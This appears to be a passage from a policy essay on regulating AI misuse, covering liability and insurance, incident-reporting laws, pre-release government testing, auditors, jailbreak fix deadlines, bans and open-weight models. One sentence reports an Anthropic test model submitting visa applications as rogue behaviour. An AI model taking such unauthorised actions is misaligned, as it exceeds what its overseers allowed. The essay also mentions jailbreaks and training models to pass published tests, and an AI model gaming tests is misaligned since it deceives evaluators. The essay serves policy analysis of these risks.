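In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care. The earlier example assumed a $1 trillion catastrophe with a yearly chance of one in a thousand. Even under strict liability, a $200 million safeguard that halved that risk was worth only $25 million a year to a developer with $50 billion.

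A negligence rule works slightly better, as Shavell noted, because a firm that takes due care avoids all liability. The safeguard would then be worth $50 million a year to the developer, but that is only a quarter of its cost, so the developer would still leave it out.

One remedy is compulsory insurance, which a developer would need before releasing a dangerous model. The insurer would inspect the safeguards and charge more for weak ones. American nuclear law works partly this way. Each reactor operator must buy about $500 million of private cover, and all the operators contribute if an accident costs more. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a reason to check the others' safeguards, because it would help to pay for their failures. They also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose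 their money if the insured disaster happens, along with special liability rules and government support for the largest losses.

But an insurer's loss is capped too. An insurer that would pay at most $20 billion faces an expected loss of only $20 million a year from this catastrophe, so it could offer a discount of about $10 million for a $200 million safeguard. Insurance would work better if insurers made the safeguard a condition of cover. A developer without it could not get insured at any premium, and so could not release the model.

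Another remedy is to charge developers for near misses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a risk too large to compensate. Suppose that there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and that a near miss happens every ten years on average. The developer's own money covers $50 million of the $1 billion expected annual loss, leaving $950 million a year that it would not pay. A charge of $9.5 billion for each near miss would make up the difference. If the safeguard halved both near misses and catastrophes, it would now save the developer an average of $500 million a year, so the developer would buy it.

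Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to catastrophes. If it were only ten to one, each charge would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer has. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a near miss that did $10 million of harm would normally support less than $100 million in punitive damages. A legislature could set a larger charge, but it would still have to guess the ratio, and developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses.

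Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that cover extreme risks so that reckless firms cannot outcompete careful ones. Faivre and Cen examine taxes, which do not require a victim to sue. A tax must be based on something measurable, such as electricity use, but a developer would owe the same electricity tax whether its safeguards were good or bad. For misuse, a tax is more useful for paying inspectors, since Faivre and Cen find that much public oversight is underfunded and that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts.

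### Counting losses

In 2009, AT&T's security chief told Congress that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year. Moore points out that this was more than the whole IT industry earned and was probably a huge exaggeration. Nobody could correct the figure properly because American banks kept their online fraud losses secret. Moore recommended making banks disclose these losses, since security firms had a reason to exaggerate the problem and victims had a reason to say nothing.

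AI law has started with incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of the most capable models. In the EU, a code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
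| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Legal duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What developers report | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | Broadly similar to California | Serious harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure, and serious security breaches |

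According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a New York report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Victims cannot sue under the Act. A violation in California, or a first violation in New York, can cost a developer up to $1 million, which is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions.

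These laws were designed to warn of disasters rather than to measure losses. California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Most of the data thefts and scams described earlier would fall below that threshold, and so would the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5. California's first yearly summary of incidents could therefore list almost no incidents even as misuse grows.

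Payment regulators do this better. The Federal Reserve collects data on fraud losses and purchase value from every large debit card issuer, so anyone can calculate a fraud rate. New York could try something similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended Act gives the state's financial regulator broad rule-making power.

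A simple count of detected misuse would be unfair to careful developers, because a firm that looks harder finds more. Testers could correct for this by planting fake misuse and measuring what share of it each developer catches.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts caught | 900 | 200 |
| Planted test accounts caught, out of 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Estimated total of abusive accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
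| Estimated number missed | 100 | 800 |

In the first row, A looks more than four times as bad as B, but the last row shows that B has the problem. The correction works only if the planted accounts behave like real ones. Developers also don't see what victims lost. Banks and police would therefore have to record whether a case involved AI, which they often won't know.

Federal policy could override the state laws. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the states as filling a gap left by Congress. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The administration has a point about duplicated work, because the two states'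 deadlines differ (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York has left room for a compromise, since its regulator may accept federal rules or guidance as an alternative for incident reporting (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*).

At the federal level, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI, which it calls "super intelligence", is building a channel for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its 120 days run out in mid-February 2027. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has already told companies to report and immediately fix rogue behaviour by their models, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The early-warning channel could catch jailbreaks that the state laws miss, but the task force did not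 discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

### Outside checks before release

Requiring every developer to pass an outside test would help with two causes of tolerance of misuse. Customers cannot judge a model's safeguards for themselves, and a developer that delays a release for more tests may lose business to one that doesn't.

US government testing of AI models is voluntary. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the government's testers at CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide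 which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order rules out using this system to create a compulsory licence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". That approach avoids delay, but a developer with weak safeguards can skip the test.

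In August, the White House decided not to publish its framework for testing AI models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Secrecy has some value because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, and attackers could learn from the questions. The government could still publish which models it tested and whether they passed, which customers and insurers would otherwise not learn.

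On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The risks listed in the accord include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

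The companies have since agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will also write its own standards, and its auditor may start a month before they are in place.

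It isn't clear what the auditors should measure either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81 percent covered only risks that the testers had defined in advance, and 79 percent reported mainly pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the tests distinguished between levels of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. In one of their examples, an older Claude model refused 97.8 percent of self-harm requests and 95.1 percent of hateful ones. Hateful requests were also more common, so despite the similar refusal rates, users would get harmful answers to them about seven times as often as to self-harm requests.

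An auditor that a company chooses and pays also has a reason to please it. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the accord as it stands, each company is to hire its own auditors. The same payment rules could work for them, although resistance to jailbreaks is harder to measure than smoke.

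### Identity checks and repair deadlines

Tiered access lets people the developer has checked use a model's dangerous abilities, so safeguards block fewer honest users. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5. Since February 2026, OpenAI has also let security specialists verify their identity so that its models refuse less of their work.

In the earlier example, a classifier with a wide safety margin blocked 20,000 harmless requests per million. If verified specialists made 15,000 of those, an identity check would cut the number of blocked harmless requests to 5,000, and the developer could keep the wide margin for everyone else. Criminals will steal or rent some verified identities, as they do with bank accounts, so a developer still has to watch how people use the model. The checks also collect personal data and make access harder for freelancers and people in poorer countries. Those are good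 reasons to limit the checks to the few model abilities that need them, and to let universities and professional bodies vouch for people.

A developer can leave a reported weakness open when other people bear the harm. A deadline for fixing severe jailbreaks would address this problem, but American law sets none. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that criminals are using to cripple banks or power grids. That promise is demanding, but it applies to a very rare event and does not cover the ordinary reports that researchers say go unanswered for months.

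A law might give developers a day to contain a critical jailbreak and a month to fix a moderate one. A rushed fix can block a lot of harmless work, but a developer could meet the one-day deadline by sending risky requests to an older model while it builds a more precise fix. It is harder to settle who should decide which jailbreaks are critical. The government assessors that CNAS proposes could do so, and they would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

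### Bans and emergency stops

According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026), an EU ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people took effect that month. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Violations can bring the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

A ban suits these apps because they have almost no honest users to protect. It also avoids putting a monetary value on the harm. American law acts later, after an image is posted. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours if the person in it reports that they did not consent, but other people may have copied it by then.

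An app that sells subscriptions needs an app store and a way to take payments. The companies that provide these are easier to reach than the app's maker, who can move abroad. Closing sellers' bank accounts hurt the spam trade for the same reason. But people can also make the same images with general-purpose models, and rules for app stores and payment companies would do little about a free open-weight model on someone's own computer.

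In June, the government used export controls as an emergency stop to suspend Fable 5. CNAS reports that no government had used these powers on an AI model before. They are poorly suited to this purpose because an order against foreign nationals, if followed to the letter, shuts out a French hospital but still lets an American criminal use the model.

Some way to suspend a model is still worth having, since a fault in a hosted model can reach millions of users in a day. A law written for the purpose could require evidence for a suspension, set an expiry date and allow an appeal. It could also let the government suspend one ability instead of the whole model. Anthropic has asked for "strong regulation" that sets rules for releases and applies equally to all leading developers, including its competitors.

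### Fraud and biological weapons compared

In 1984, Shavell set out four considerations for judging when safety rules work better than liability. They lead to very different conclusions for AI-aided fraud and for AI help with a biological weapon.

| | AI-aided fraud | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Can the responsible firm pay for the harm? | Usually | No |
| Will victims find the right party and claim? | Often from a bank, seldom from a developer | Perhaps not, since investigators may never identify the model |
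| Who knows most about the risk? | Banks and developers, who see cases every day | Developers know the model, and governments hold secret intelligence about weapons |
| What does a strict rule cost? | A lot, because fraudsters ask for ordinary letters | Less, because few people need the most dangerous answers |

Refunds and a loss budget suit fraud. A loss budget is a level of fraud that an industry plans for and agrees not to exceed. A bank refunds the victim, and the AI developer might contribute if the criminal used a severe jailbreak that the developer had left unfixed. If losses exceed the budget, the regulator can demand stronger defences and will know within months whether they worked.

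A budget for engineered pandemics would be useless, because a run of quiet years would not show whether the industry was keeping to it, and refunds cannot help people who have died. The limit has to apply before release, to things that testers can check. For example, if a model without safeguards substantially helps novices with the steps towards a weapon, a rule could bar the developer from releasing it until its defences have survived a set amount of expert attack. The developer could not release the model's files at all unless it had first removed that ability.

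As a partial safeguard, California and New York require large developers to publish how they decide that a risk is catastrophic and what they do about it. But each developer chooses its own threshold, so in effect the firms decide how large a loss to tolerate, even though it would fall on everyone.

A limit on biology questions will frustrate honest scientists, but some burden is justified even if the forecasts of the benefit are much too high. The experts forecast in 2025 that safeguards on models and checks on DNA orders could together lower the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 1.1 percentage points. That would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average. Assuming the measures cost $100 million a year, each life saved would cost about $91,000. If the experts overestimated the benefit a hundredfold, the cost would be about $9 million per life, still less than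 the roughly $13 million that American agencies use when they assess safety rules. If they overestimated it a thousandfold, the measures would not be worth the money.

Cyberattacks fall between the two cases. A developer can compensate a company for stolen files, but an attack on a power grid could cost more than any developer owns. Defenders also need attackers' abilities far more often than doctors need instructions for a weapon.

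### If strict rules drive users to open-weight models

Every rule that makes a closed model less useful gives people a reason to stop using it. Attackers may then switch to an open-weight model with no monitoring, while law-abiding defenders are stuck with the restricted one. In *US lifting export control restrictions*, CyberScoop expected the safeguards Anthropic added in June to make defensive work with Fable 5 even harder.

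For fraud, this objection is largely right. Open-weight models already write convincing letters, so a strict rule on closed models would annoy honest users and stop few scams. Banks, phone companies and advertising platforms can act against fraud no matter which model the criminal used, so spending money there will probably prevent more of it.

The lead that closed models still hold helps against hacking only if defenders get the new abilities first. The June order provides for this by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use the most capable models where appropriate, and by setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Tiered access serves the same aim. The lead would be wasted if a rule delayed everyone equally, or if defenders got early access but took three months to install each patch.

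For biological weapons, the existence of open-weight models is a reason to regulate them too. The EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models already cover open-weight ones, but a developer in another country may ignore those rules. Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes limit a model voluntarily, but also that one such step may achieve little. Until the main AI-producing countries agree on a limit, checks on orders for synthetic DNA are a better safeguard than rules for closed models alone, because the checks apply to every customer, whichever model gave the advice.
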